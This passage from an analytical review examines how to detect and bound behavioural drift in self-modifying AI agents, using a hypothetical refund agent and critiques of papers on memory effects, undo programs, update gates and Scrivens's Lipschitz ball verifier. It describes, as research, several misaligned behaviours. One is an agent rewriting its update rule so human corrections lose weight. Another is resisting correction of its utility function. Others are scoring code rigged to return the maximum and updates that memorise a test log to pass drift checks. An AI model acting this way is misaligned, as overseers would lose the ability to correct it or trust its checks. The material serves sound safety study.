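The company could also treat memory as part of the input. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* takes this view of ordinary learning algorithms. Their choices change with experience, but they follow a single fixed policy if a policy is a map from the whole history to an action. A new note in memory then changes the input but not the function, so functional drift is zero by definition. The third premise becomes harder to meet, because the reference inputs now have to represent the combinations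 of request and memory that the agent will meet. The company has to test these same combinations whether or not it treats memory as part of the input.

If memory changes only at night, one snapshot is enough for each update, and the check still takes 10,000 runs of the new version. The check takes many more runs if the agent writes notes during conversations, or if the company wants a guarantee that covers future memories. With 100 possible notes, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible memories, or about 10³⁰. If the agent retrieves at most three notes for any request, there are 166,751 possible sets of notes, and testing each set with every logged request would take about 1.7 billion runs.

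In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a manageable sample of such combinations. They ran a fixed set of requests against read-only copies of an agent's memory, taken after different numbers of interactions, and then ran the same requests with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

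The agents included office assistants with eight memory designs and agents on OpenClaw, a platform for assistants with access to a user's files and credentials. In both groups, the rate of memory-induced violations rose as memory grew, although nobody was attacking the agents. In one example, an assistant summarised two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and later told a third employee to expect £20,000. The researchers shuffled the order of past interactions and found that the accumulated content mattered more than its order. This reduces the work of testing, because a tester who can ignore order has far fewer histories to cover.

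The requests had to be kept fixed to isolate the effect of memory. In a test on an Enron employee's mailbox, cumulative violations rose even for an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The refund company therefore couldn't tell from a rising number of incidents whether memory was responsible. Running its 10,000 requests on each of ten snapshots would take 100,000 runs, plus 10,000 without memory.

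Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that predicts violations from the retrieved memories before the agent replies. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in two tests on new requests. Those figures don't account for false alarms, but such a monitor could help the company choose which combinations to test. Finding out which note caused a change takes longer. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), it requires rerunning the task with one memory neutralised and everything else fixed, which is too slow to do for every retrieved memory while the agent is in use.

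### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

When something goes wrong, the prompt is the easiest part of the agent to inspect and restore. In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam examines whether restoring it also restores the agent's behaviour. Tallam divides an agent into five layers:

1. pretraining, which produces the original weights;
2. post-training alignment, which instils habits such as refusing harmful requests;
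3. self-narrative, a written description of the agent's character that the agent may be able to edit;
4. memory;
5. later changes to the weights.

People can read the self-narrative and restore an earlier copy. They can also read the memory, but its effect on later decisions is harder to predict. Changes to weights are the hardest to interpret.

The experiment used an agent running on the model gpt-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited one called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited description was in place, the agent received repeated messages from users who wanted speed and confidence, and it decided which of these interactions to store. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the stored interactions.

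Each version of the agent answered five questions, on an urgent security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vendor contract and a software fix. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Condition | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
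| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, with memory | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is the share of a change that remains after someone tries to reverse it. Tallam computes it from the scores for the edited style:

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the shift survived. The agents in the first and last rows had the same model and the same self-description, so checking those two parts would have shown no difference.

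Tallam calls the result preliminary, and the number deserves little weight because it comes from five questions, one family of models and one automated judge. Raising the judge's score by one point on one answer in the last row would change the ratio by 0.04. The same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for thoroughness. The edited style had reached the top of the scale before the agent stored anything, so the scores could not show any further increase from memory.

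The experiment also did not test the agent storing the same messages under its original description. It is therefore unclear whether the edited description affected what the agent remembered, or whether the users' requests for speed would have had the same effect anyway. An agent that gives brief answers to users who asked for them may be working properly. But for a drift check, it matters more that memory changed the answers than why it did.

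### Testing whether an edit can be undone

A more thorough way to reverse a change is to restore every part it affected. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to make useful edits to an agent's harness and to write programs to undo them. The edits affected things such as settings, tools, files and network connections.

An undo program often needs information that the edit destroys. If an edit changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new state contains only the 60, so the agent has to record the 30 beforehand. It also has to record whether the setting existed before the edit, because if it did not, the undo program should delete it.

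For each edit, the test started from a harness state, recorded the necessary information, applied the edit, ran the undo program and compared the result with the starting state. It repeated this on 20 hidden states similar to those used in development and on 20 with a different structure, such as unfamiliar nested settings. An edit passed only if recovery succeeded in at least 19 of the 20 states in each group. An edit also failed if it affected anything its author had not declared.

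Of 600 tasks, 478 produced an edit that improved the agent's capability. Of those edits, 197 (about 41%) failed the recovery test, so they could not be reliably reversed.

Most of the 197 edits could still be reversed. The original language for undo programs had no commands for restoring files, network connections and some other parts of the harness. With a richer language, a separate program that could see the hidden information recovered 191 of them. The model itself repaired 180 when it had the richer language, feedback and up to four attempts. Sah and colleagues attribute the separate program's six failures to that program's limitations.

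Saved copies worked better than undo programs where both were available. When other changes affected different parts of the harness, restoring a saved copy of the relevant part succeeded in all 300 cases, compared with 243 for the undo programs. When the changes affected the same part, saved copies succeeded in 159 cases and undo programs in 131.

Restoring the state gives a stronger guarantee than measuring low drift on a sample. If every part that determines the agent's actions is the same as before, F is the same function for all requests, including those not in the log. But the guarantee extends only to the restored parts. The *EvoUndo* test does not cover outside services, such as a payment provider. A bad note may also have led the agent to write further notes or tools, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well agents can repair these later effects.

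### Changes to the update procedure

An update can change U while leaving F the same for every request and every memory. For example, the agent might rewrite its nightly script to select candidates by customer ratings instead of compliance with policy. Even a perfect measurement of functional drift would be zero the next day, because the rewrite would only change which versions are chosen on later nights.

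The company still has some protection if its drift check is outside the agent's control and uses a fixed anchor. Tomorrow's version has to pass the same check no matter how the script produces it. The protection disappears if the agent can also edit the cap, the anchor or the code that compares them.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that safety also requires the agent to remain correctable. In their example, a learner responds to both task rewards and human corrections, then edits its update rule until corrections have almost no weight. The learner can still perform well while the same corrections change it less and less.

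The experiment offers only weak support. It compared two copies of a classifier trained on synthetic data, one that stopped training early and one that continued. Their accuracies were 91.7% and 91.5%. The same small correction then improved their accuracy on related cases by 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points, respectively. This 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points. Neither classifier edited its own update procedure.

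The test they propose is more useful than this result. The company could train copies of the anchor and the new version on the same 100 corrections, such as examples of claims to refuse, and compare how much each copy improves on other claims. This would reveal some changes to U that no comparison of current replies could detect. But it would cover only one kind of correction and one round of learning, so the agent could still respond differently to other corrections or after further updates.

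### When self-modification is harmless

Another approach is to design an agent that has no reason to make harmful changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues study this in a model like that of Tětek and colleagues, except that the agent optimises perfectly and can also replace its utility function. Its behaviour depends on how it values a possible change.

Suppose the refund agent gets 0.8 utility per step for following company policy, and the discount factor is 0.9. It can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it did, it would handle requests carelessly from the next step on, getting 0.3 per step by its original utility function.

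| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy the agent expects to follow later | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | The current one | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it installs | 8 | 3.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its new utility function will rate everything as perfect. The ignorant agent does not foresee that the change will affect its actions, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. It earns 0.8 at the current step and expects 0.3 at each later one, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.5.

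Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. If the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, its expected utility would be lower than if it had kept a better policy, because it gives every observation a positive probability. Installing the worse policy would therefore not be optimal. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

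This theorem protects utility but does not limit functional drift. A realistic agent could install a policy that acts differently on every request, as long as the new actions are equally good by its original standard. The guarantee also covers only histories that result from the agent's own choices, so a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise. Tětek and colleagues showed that imperfect optimisers can deteriorate.

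If the original utility function is wrong, the guarantee works against the designers, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct the function. The agent may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring if doing either lowers its expected utility.

Nobody can currently verify that an agent built on a language model has realistic values in this sense. But the company can avoid a similar mistake in its selection rule. If the agent can edit the code that scores candidate updates, and each candidate is scored by its own version of that code, a candidate whose code always returns the maximum score will be selected. Scoring every candidate with the current scoring code removes that advantage.

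### Estimating drift on a fixed sample

Even when the company measures the right function, it estimates drift from a sample of requests. If an update is chosen without using the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average drift measured on 10,000 requests is within about 0.014 of its true value. If the update procedure tries 1,000 candidates from a list fixed in advance, the margin that covers all of them is about 0.023, and for a million candidates it is about 0.030.

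A self-modifying agent has no such list, because each version can create new options for the next. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when learning from a finite sample remains reliable under these conditions. Their answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of rules the agent could reach. For yes-or-no rules, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of requests that the family can label in every possible way. Rules that pay a request when its score exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can pay the lower-scoring of two requests and refuse the higher-scoring one. If the rules can use polynomials in the score up to degree d, the dimension is d + 1.

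The paper's main theorem assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, some sample size is sufficient for every distribution if and only if the set of all reachable rules has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a single rule has dimension 0 but the set of all rules that successive versions might use can have infinite dimension. If an agent modifies several parts at once, the limit has to apply to everything those parts can do in combination.

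The theorem concerns prediction errors, but the same reasoning applies to drift in yes-or-no decisions. We can mark each request 1 if a version's decision differs from the anchor's and 0 if it matches. With a fixed anchor, this only flips the labels on the same requests for every version, so the marks have the same VC dimension as the decisions.

Memory can make the VC dimension very large. Agents that can store any table of 10,000 decisions have a VC dimension of at least 10,000. An update could store the anchor's decision for each of the 10,000 logged requests and decide every other request the opposite way. Measured drift would be zero, but almost every new request would get a different decision from the anchor's. A less extreme version can arise without deliberate evasion if the procedure keeps trying candidates on the same log and retains those that pass.

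Wang and colleagues propose accepting an update only if it passes two tests. The new family of rules must stay inside a fixed family with VC dimension at most K, and the measured error must fall by more than 2ε + τ, where τ is the required improvement and ε is the sampling error. Up to a constant factor, with n validation examples and a failure probability of δ,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n).

With high probability, every accepted update then reduces the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same examples for any number of updates, as long as nobody used them to choose the family or the thresholds.

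Bounding drift with this formula takes a lot of data. If we ignore the constant, the sampling error is about 0.1 with 10,000 requests and a dimension of 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about a million requests. With 10,000 requests and a dimension of 10,000, the error is about 1, so the bound is vacuous. These are worst cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such bounds predict, but a company that relies on this tendency no longer has a guarantee.

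A fresh sample avoids the dependence on K. If the company finalizes the new version first and then draws 10,000 requests that played no part in creating it, Hoeffding's inequality applies however many versions the agent could have reached. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over 100 nightly updates, the margin must rise from 0.014 to about 0.020. The company could set aside half of each day's requests for this, but it would have to keep them where neither the agent nor its update procedure could read them.

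## A test case: the Lipschitz ball verifier

If the company could prove that every version close enough to a safe one was also safe, it could accept such versions without testing each one. The most explicit attempt at such a guarantee is in two single-author preprints by Scrivens. The theory paper introduced earlier sets out the mathematics of the ball verifier, and a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tests it on simulated robots and a language model.

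The verifier limits the distance between old and new weights, so it controls parameter change instead of functional drift. A Lipschitz constant then converts that distance into a limit on behaviour.

### The proof

In the simplest experiment, a robot crosses a flat square with three round obstacles. A neural network with 240 weights steers it. A controller is unsafe if the robot's centre ever enters an obstacle. The test domain is a fixed set of 100 pairs of starting points and targets.

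Let θ₀ be the current weights. The margin m is the closest the robot comes to any obstacle in any of the 100 runs. Suppose that new weights θ can move the robot, at any moment of any run, by at most L‖θ − θ₀‖, where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. The verifier accepts θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m/L.

The new path then stays less than L × (m/L) = m from the old one. Every point on the old path was at least m from every obstacle, so the new path cannot reach an obstacle. Every accepted controller is therefore safe on the 100 tested pairs.

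With m = 0.3260 and L = 44.57, the radius is 0.3260/44.57 = 0.0073. If all 240 weights change by the same amount, each can change by about 0.00047.

Scrivens drew 200 random controllers from inside this ball, and all were safe. He then made 500 random proposals with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per weight. The verifier accepted all of them, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

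A gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well, because every proposal was safe. The run also shows no accumulated improvement. A typical proposal was about 0.005 long, so if each had started from the last one accepted, the controller would probably have left the ball within about three steps.

To keep its guarantee, the verifier rejects nearly all larger changes, including safe ones. At a standard deviation of 0.01, which Scrivens used to test other gates, a typical change is about 21 times as long as the ball's radius. About 19% of such changes are safe, but the verifier accepts practically none of them.

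### Estimated and proven constants

The value 44.57 is an estimate. Scrivens changed the weights 250 times at random and 50 times along single axes, measured how far the robot's path moved relative to each change, and multiplied the largest ratio by 2.5. Each measured ratio is only a lower bound on L, but the proof requires an upper bound.

A simple case shows how far the estimate can fall below the true constant. Suppose the robot's position depended on one combination of the weights, to which all 240 contributed equally. Most random changes would be nearly perpendicular to that combination. The best of 250 would typically give about a fifth of the true slope, and a change to a single weight would give about a fifteenth. After multiplying by 2.5, the estimate would be only about half the true constant, so the ball would be about twice as wide as the proof allows.

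Random tests inside the ball have the same weakness, since they rarely try changes in the worst direction. An optimiser might find that direction if moving that way raised the reward. Scrivens lists as a limitation that he did not test adversarial changes.

He also calculated analytical constants, which he describes as provable, for controllers of different sizes. The 240-weight controller in this comparison has a different margin from the one above.

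| Weights | Margin | Estimated constant | Analytical constant | Radius from estimate | Radius from analytical constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The estimated constant hardly changes with size, but the analytical one grows more than a hundredfold. At 17,408 weights, a radius of 0.00003 allows each weight to change by about 0.0000002 if all change equally.

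Scrivens reports that the usable size of a random change shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. This result uses the estimated radius. For the largest controller, he gives a usable standard deviation of 0.00018, which is 0.0238 divided by the square root of 17,408. The analytical radius would require changes about 770 times smaller. His claim that safety is certain and his claim that updates can be a usable size therefore rest on different radii.

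The analytical constants also need more support than his appendix gives them. One of his two methods uses Grönwall's inequality, a standard limit on how fast solutions of differential equations can separate:

‖change in u‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ × exp(‖W_rec‖T) × T × ‖change in weights‖.

Here u is the controller's command, T is the length of the task, and W_out and W_rec are two of the network's weight matrices. For one 240-weight controller, the formula gives a constant of 3,227. As written, the formula bounds the change in the command, but the ball proof needs a bound on the change in the robot's position. Position also depends on the physics, and it affects what the controller observes next.

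The constants in the table come from the second method, which tracks how sensitive the path is to each weight. Solving its equation along the current path gives the slope at the centre of the ball. A proof would also have to bound how much steeper the slope can get elsewhere in the ball, which the appendix does not do.

### Ball chaining

A single ball leaves the controller little room to improve. In one experiment, a gradient-guided search used 95% of the radius and raised the controller's performance score by 2.95%, from 0.2287 to 0.2355.

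Ball chaining repeats the process. The system measures the current controller's margin, estimates L and computes a radius. It accepts proposals inside that radius, moves to the one that performs best, and runs the full safety test again. The new controller becomes the centre of the next ball, and so the new anchor, only if it passes with a positive margin.

The proof alone does not show that chaining reaches further than a single ball. Suppose every stage uses 95% of its radius and reduces the margin to an obstacle as fast as L allows. Each stage then leaves only 5% of the margin, so the next radius is 5% of the last, and the total distance never exceeds the first radius. Chaining helps when the margin shrinks more slowly or grows.

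Scrivens ran ten stages on each of three tasks. Reacher is a standard simulation of an arm with two joints. The gains are averages over five random seeds, and the margins come from one run of each task.

| Task | Gain | Margin, first to last stage | Unsafe controllers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with three obstacles | 10.4% in performance | 0.357 to 0.050 | None |
| Reacher | 4.31 in reward | 2.88 to 5.61 | None |
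| Reacher with added obstacles | 3.21 in reward | 0.046 to 0.001 | 6 in 400 checks on one seed |

On plain Reacher, a controller counted as safe if its average reward was at least −20, so raising the reward increased the margin almost by definition. Scrivens nevertheless calls the growing margin remarkable and concludes that improvement made the system safer.

The added obstacles made a better test because safety and reward could conflict. In the run with published details, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005, and reward did not visibly increase over the last four stages. Scrivens acknowledges that margins may shrink towards zero when an optimiser pushes against a constraint. His claim that chaining allows unbounded improvement therefore lacks support in such tasks.

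If the margin and the constant are correct, the proof rules out accepting even one unsafe controller. The verifier accepted six, so the margin, the constant, or both must have been wrong on that seed. The error is more likely to be in the constant, which the system re-estimates at every stage.

### A large language model

Scrivens applied the same idea to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion weights. He used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here with about 1.26 million weights. The verifier accepted any training step that stayed inside the current ball without a safety test. When a step left the ball, the system tested the model on a set of adversarial prompts and, if it passed, centred a new ball on the new weights.

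| | 10 test prompts | 50 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside the ball | 158 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Prompt checks | 42 | 49 |
| Failed checks | 0 | 20 |
| Distance moved | 2.583 | 2.093 |
| Final pass rate | 100% | 98% |
| Final model judged safe | Yes | No |

In the first run, the model moved 234 times the ball's radius of 0.0110. If this is the distance from the starting weights, as in the robot experiments, the 42 moves from one centre to the next must have averaged more than five radii each, but a ball extends only one radius from its centre. Most of the distance therefore came from steps that the verifier would reject but that passed the test on the ten prompts.

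The radius has no sound basis. Scrivens computed it as 1.0/90.59, where 1.0 is the model's pass rate and 90.59 is the sum of the estimated Lipschitz constants of its layers. The numerator should instead be the margin, which is how far the pass rate can fall before the model counts as unsafe. In the run with 50 prompts, a single failure (a 98% pass rate) was enough to count as unsafe, so the margin was at most 0.02. With the same constant, the radius would be at most 0.00022, a fiftieth of the one he used.

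Even with the margin corrected, the pass rate may have no finite Lipschitz constant L. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, its pass rate on ten prompts can take only 11 values. Somewhere between weights that pass all ten and weights that fail one, the rate must jump by at least 0.1, as a refund decision jumps at its threshold, so no finite L exists. Such a pass rate has a finite L only if it never changes, in which case the gate is unnecessary.

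Rounding sets a smallest possible step between weights, so the Lipschitz constant is finite, but it could still be enormous. If 90.59 describes differences in pass rate, measuring with smaller steps across a jump in that rate would have given a larger figure. If it describes something smoother, such as the model's token probabilities, the margin has to be in the same units.

The run with 50 prompts ended with a model that was unsafe by Scrivens's own test. This should not have happened, because a ball centred on a safe model should contain only safe models, and a model that fails its check should not become the next centre. Either the verifier accepted an unsafe step, or a model that had failed its check stayed in place.

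The verifier accepted similar shares of steps in both runs, and Scrivens concludes from this that the mechanism and its guarantee do not depend on the choice of prompts. But the verifier measures only distance between weights, so its acceptance rate does not show whether the accepted models are safe. He acknowledges that the experiment validates the mechanism and not the adequacy of the safety test.

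A model that passes a short test but fails a longer one is an example of a more general problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, in a formal setting where agents are programs, accepted updates can raise a limited score in every round while the true score falls.

### Smoother measures of safety

An earlier experiment in the theory paper avoids the jumps. Scrivens trained GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts real text better. He counted the model as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. Perplexity varies smoothly with the weights, so it can have a Lipschitz constant over a limited region, but it measures fluency rather than harmful conduct.

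Dividing the margin, 16.31, by the estimated constant, 0.168, gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of trained weights. All 50 random changes inside the capped ball were safe, and eight of 100 outside it were unsafe. He reports that all eight lay more than 1.5 radii from the centre. If any of them lay within 97 of the centre, the estimated constant was too small, and only the cap kept the verifier from accepting that change.

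Such an error would not be surprising. Scrivens tried 100 random directions among 147,456 trainable weights and multiplied the result by five. In the simple case above, with one important combination of weights, this method would give an estimate of about 3.5% of the true constant.

He also derives a formula for the transformer constants discussed earlier. For a network with Qwen's dimensions, it allows a radius of only 0.00011 per layer, which is enough for about two training steps. The final check omits the later layers' constants, although they appear in his derivation.

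*SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of weights directly, by computing the largest box around a policy's weights within which every policy is safe on a chosen set of states. A test of whether the policy picks a safe action jumps as the weights change, just as a pass rate does, so the method uses a smooth score instead. If n actions are safe in a given state, a score above n/(n + 1) guarantees that the policy picks one of them.

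The total probability on the safe actions would be a score with this property. If it exceeds n/(n + 1), at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(n + 1). All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. A safe policy may still fail to exceed this threshold.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) computes a connected region of weights in which every point meets a given requirement. It then moves any proposed update back into that region, whatever data or training method produced it. Both approaches replace the single constant with a calculation about a particular network, but someone still has to choose the requirement and the inputs.

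### The theorem about classifier gates

Scrivens contrasts the ball verifier with gates that classify updates. Such a gate computes features of a proposed update and accepts it if they look safe. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never effectively stops accepting improvements.

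His theorem says that a classifier cannot achieve both when its risk falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1. Let P⁺ be the distribution of features among safe proposals and P⁻ their distribution among unsafe ones. The probability of accepting a safe proposal is the total of P⁺ over the region the gate accepts. Writing P⁺ as (P⁺/P⁻) × P⁻ and applying Hölder's inequality gives

t ≤ C δ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and C = exp(β D_α(P⁺‖P⁻)),

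where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. Each tₙ is then at most a constant times 1/n^(pβ). The sum of these terms is finite when pβ exceeds 1, and a large enough α ensures that it does.

Suppose the features reduce to one normally distributed number whose means for safe and unsafe proposals are one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, the bound is t ≤ 2.72 δ^(2/3), so making the gate accept unsafe proposals a thousand times less often lowers the limit on t a hundredfold. For the same example, Scrivens calculates that if the false-acceptance probabilities over a million proposals sum to at most 1, the acceptance probabilities for safe proposals can sum to at most about 87.

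The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that any features a safe proposal might have could also belong to an unsafe one. It also needs D_α to be finite for a large enough α, and in its basic form it needs both distributions to stay the same over time. Scrivens names several exceptions:

- A classifier can succeed if the features separate safe from unsafe proposals perfectly, perhaps because the designers restricted the updates in advance.
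- The result may not apply when weights can take only discrete values.
- If risk falls more slowly than the theorem requires, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the best classifier may satisfy both conditions, though its total acceptances grow very slowly.
- Over a short deployment with a generous risk budget, a classifier may accept enough updates to be useful.

The theorem's limit comes from holding the quality of the evidence fixed, but a gate can also gather more evidence. In the example, accepting half of all safe proposals at a false-acceptance rate of one in a million requires averages about 4.75 standard deviations apart. Averaging n independent test results divides the spread by √n, so this would take about 23 times as much evidence per proposal. Sengupta's gate does this by requiring more data for later tests.

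Classification and verification also differ less than Scrivens suggests. The ball verifier is itself a rule that accepts or rejects proposals based on their weights. The ball contains some safe proposals and no unsafe ones, which contradicts the overlap assumption if the features are the weights themselves. His separation result is that, under this assumption, no classifier can accept any proposals with zero risk, but a verifier can. Both parts of the result can hold only if the classifier uses a summary that mixes safe and unsafe updates, and the verifier uses the weights. The verifier's advantage is that it has the exact weights, a tested centre and a valid constant.

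Scrivens's experiments do not settle the matter. He tested 18 classifier gates, including a deep network with 100% accuracy on its training data, and none met his two conditions. A gate with a fixed threshold and a constant error rate must fail them eventually, because its total risk grows without limit. The classifiers also faced much larger changes than those the verifier accepted. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the verifier made no errors but accepted no changes.

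### Independent checks

No independent replication or critique of either preprint appears to have been published by October 2026. The record for *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* on Zenodo, a public repository, describes Scrivens as an independent researcher. It contains only a PDF, not the experiment scripts the paper names.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Scrivens gives an average of 1.4 unsafe acceptances per seed on Reacher with obstacles, but reports six on one seed and none on the other four, which averages 1.2. He puts the time for the 42 checks in the first Qwen run at about 21 minutes, but lists 754 seconds, or under 13 minutes, for the whole run. Neither affects the proof, but both are reasons to want to see the code.

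### The six premises

The robot experiments satisfy more of the argument's premises than the language-model experiment does.

| Premise | Simulated robot | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The distance limits the harms that matter | Holds for collisions if the constant is valid | Fails, because the pass rate has no usable constant |
| 2. Small changes in output mean small changes in decisions | The constant covers the whole step from weights to position | Fails, because a tiny change can turn a pass into a failure |
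| 3. The reference inputs represent deployment | Assumed; the proof covers 100 pairs of starts and targets | Doubtful; 50 prompts gave a different verdict from ten |
| 4. Small changes stay small over a long task | Holds for runs of a fixed length if the constant is valid | Not established beyond the test prompts |
| 5. Bounds on each update limit the total change | Holds inside one ball; chaining needs a full test at each new centre | Depends on the prompt checks |
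| 6. The measurement includes everything that can change | Holds, because only the weights change | Holds in the experiment, but not for an agent with changing memory or tools |

For the fourth premise, the robot's constant already accounts for how much differences grow over its four-second runs. A longer run would need a new and probably larger constant. For the third premise, the frequency-ratio rule gives no bound for starting points outside the tested set, and a robot starting from one of them might pass much closer to an obstacle.

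The refund agent as a whole could not rely on this verifier, because a new memory note changes no weights and the verifier would measure a distance of zero and accept it. The method is better suited to a small component, such as a network that scores refund requests. Suppose each score changes by at most 10 times the distance the weights move. If every forbidden request in the log scores below 0.4, as in the earlier margin example, any update of less than 0.01 keeps them all below the payment threshold of 0.5. But a forbidden gift-card request that isn't in the log might already score 0.499, and the same update could push it over the threshold.
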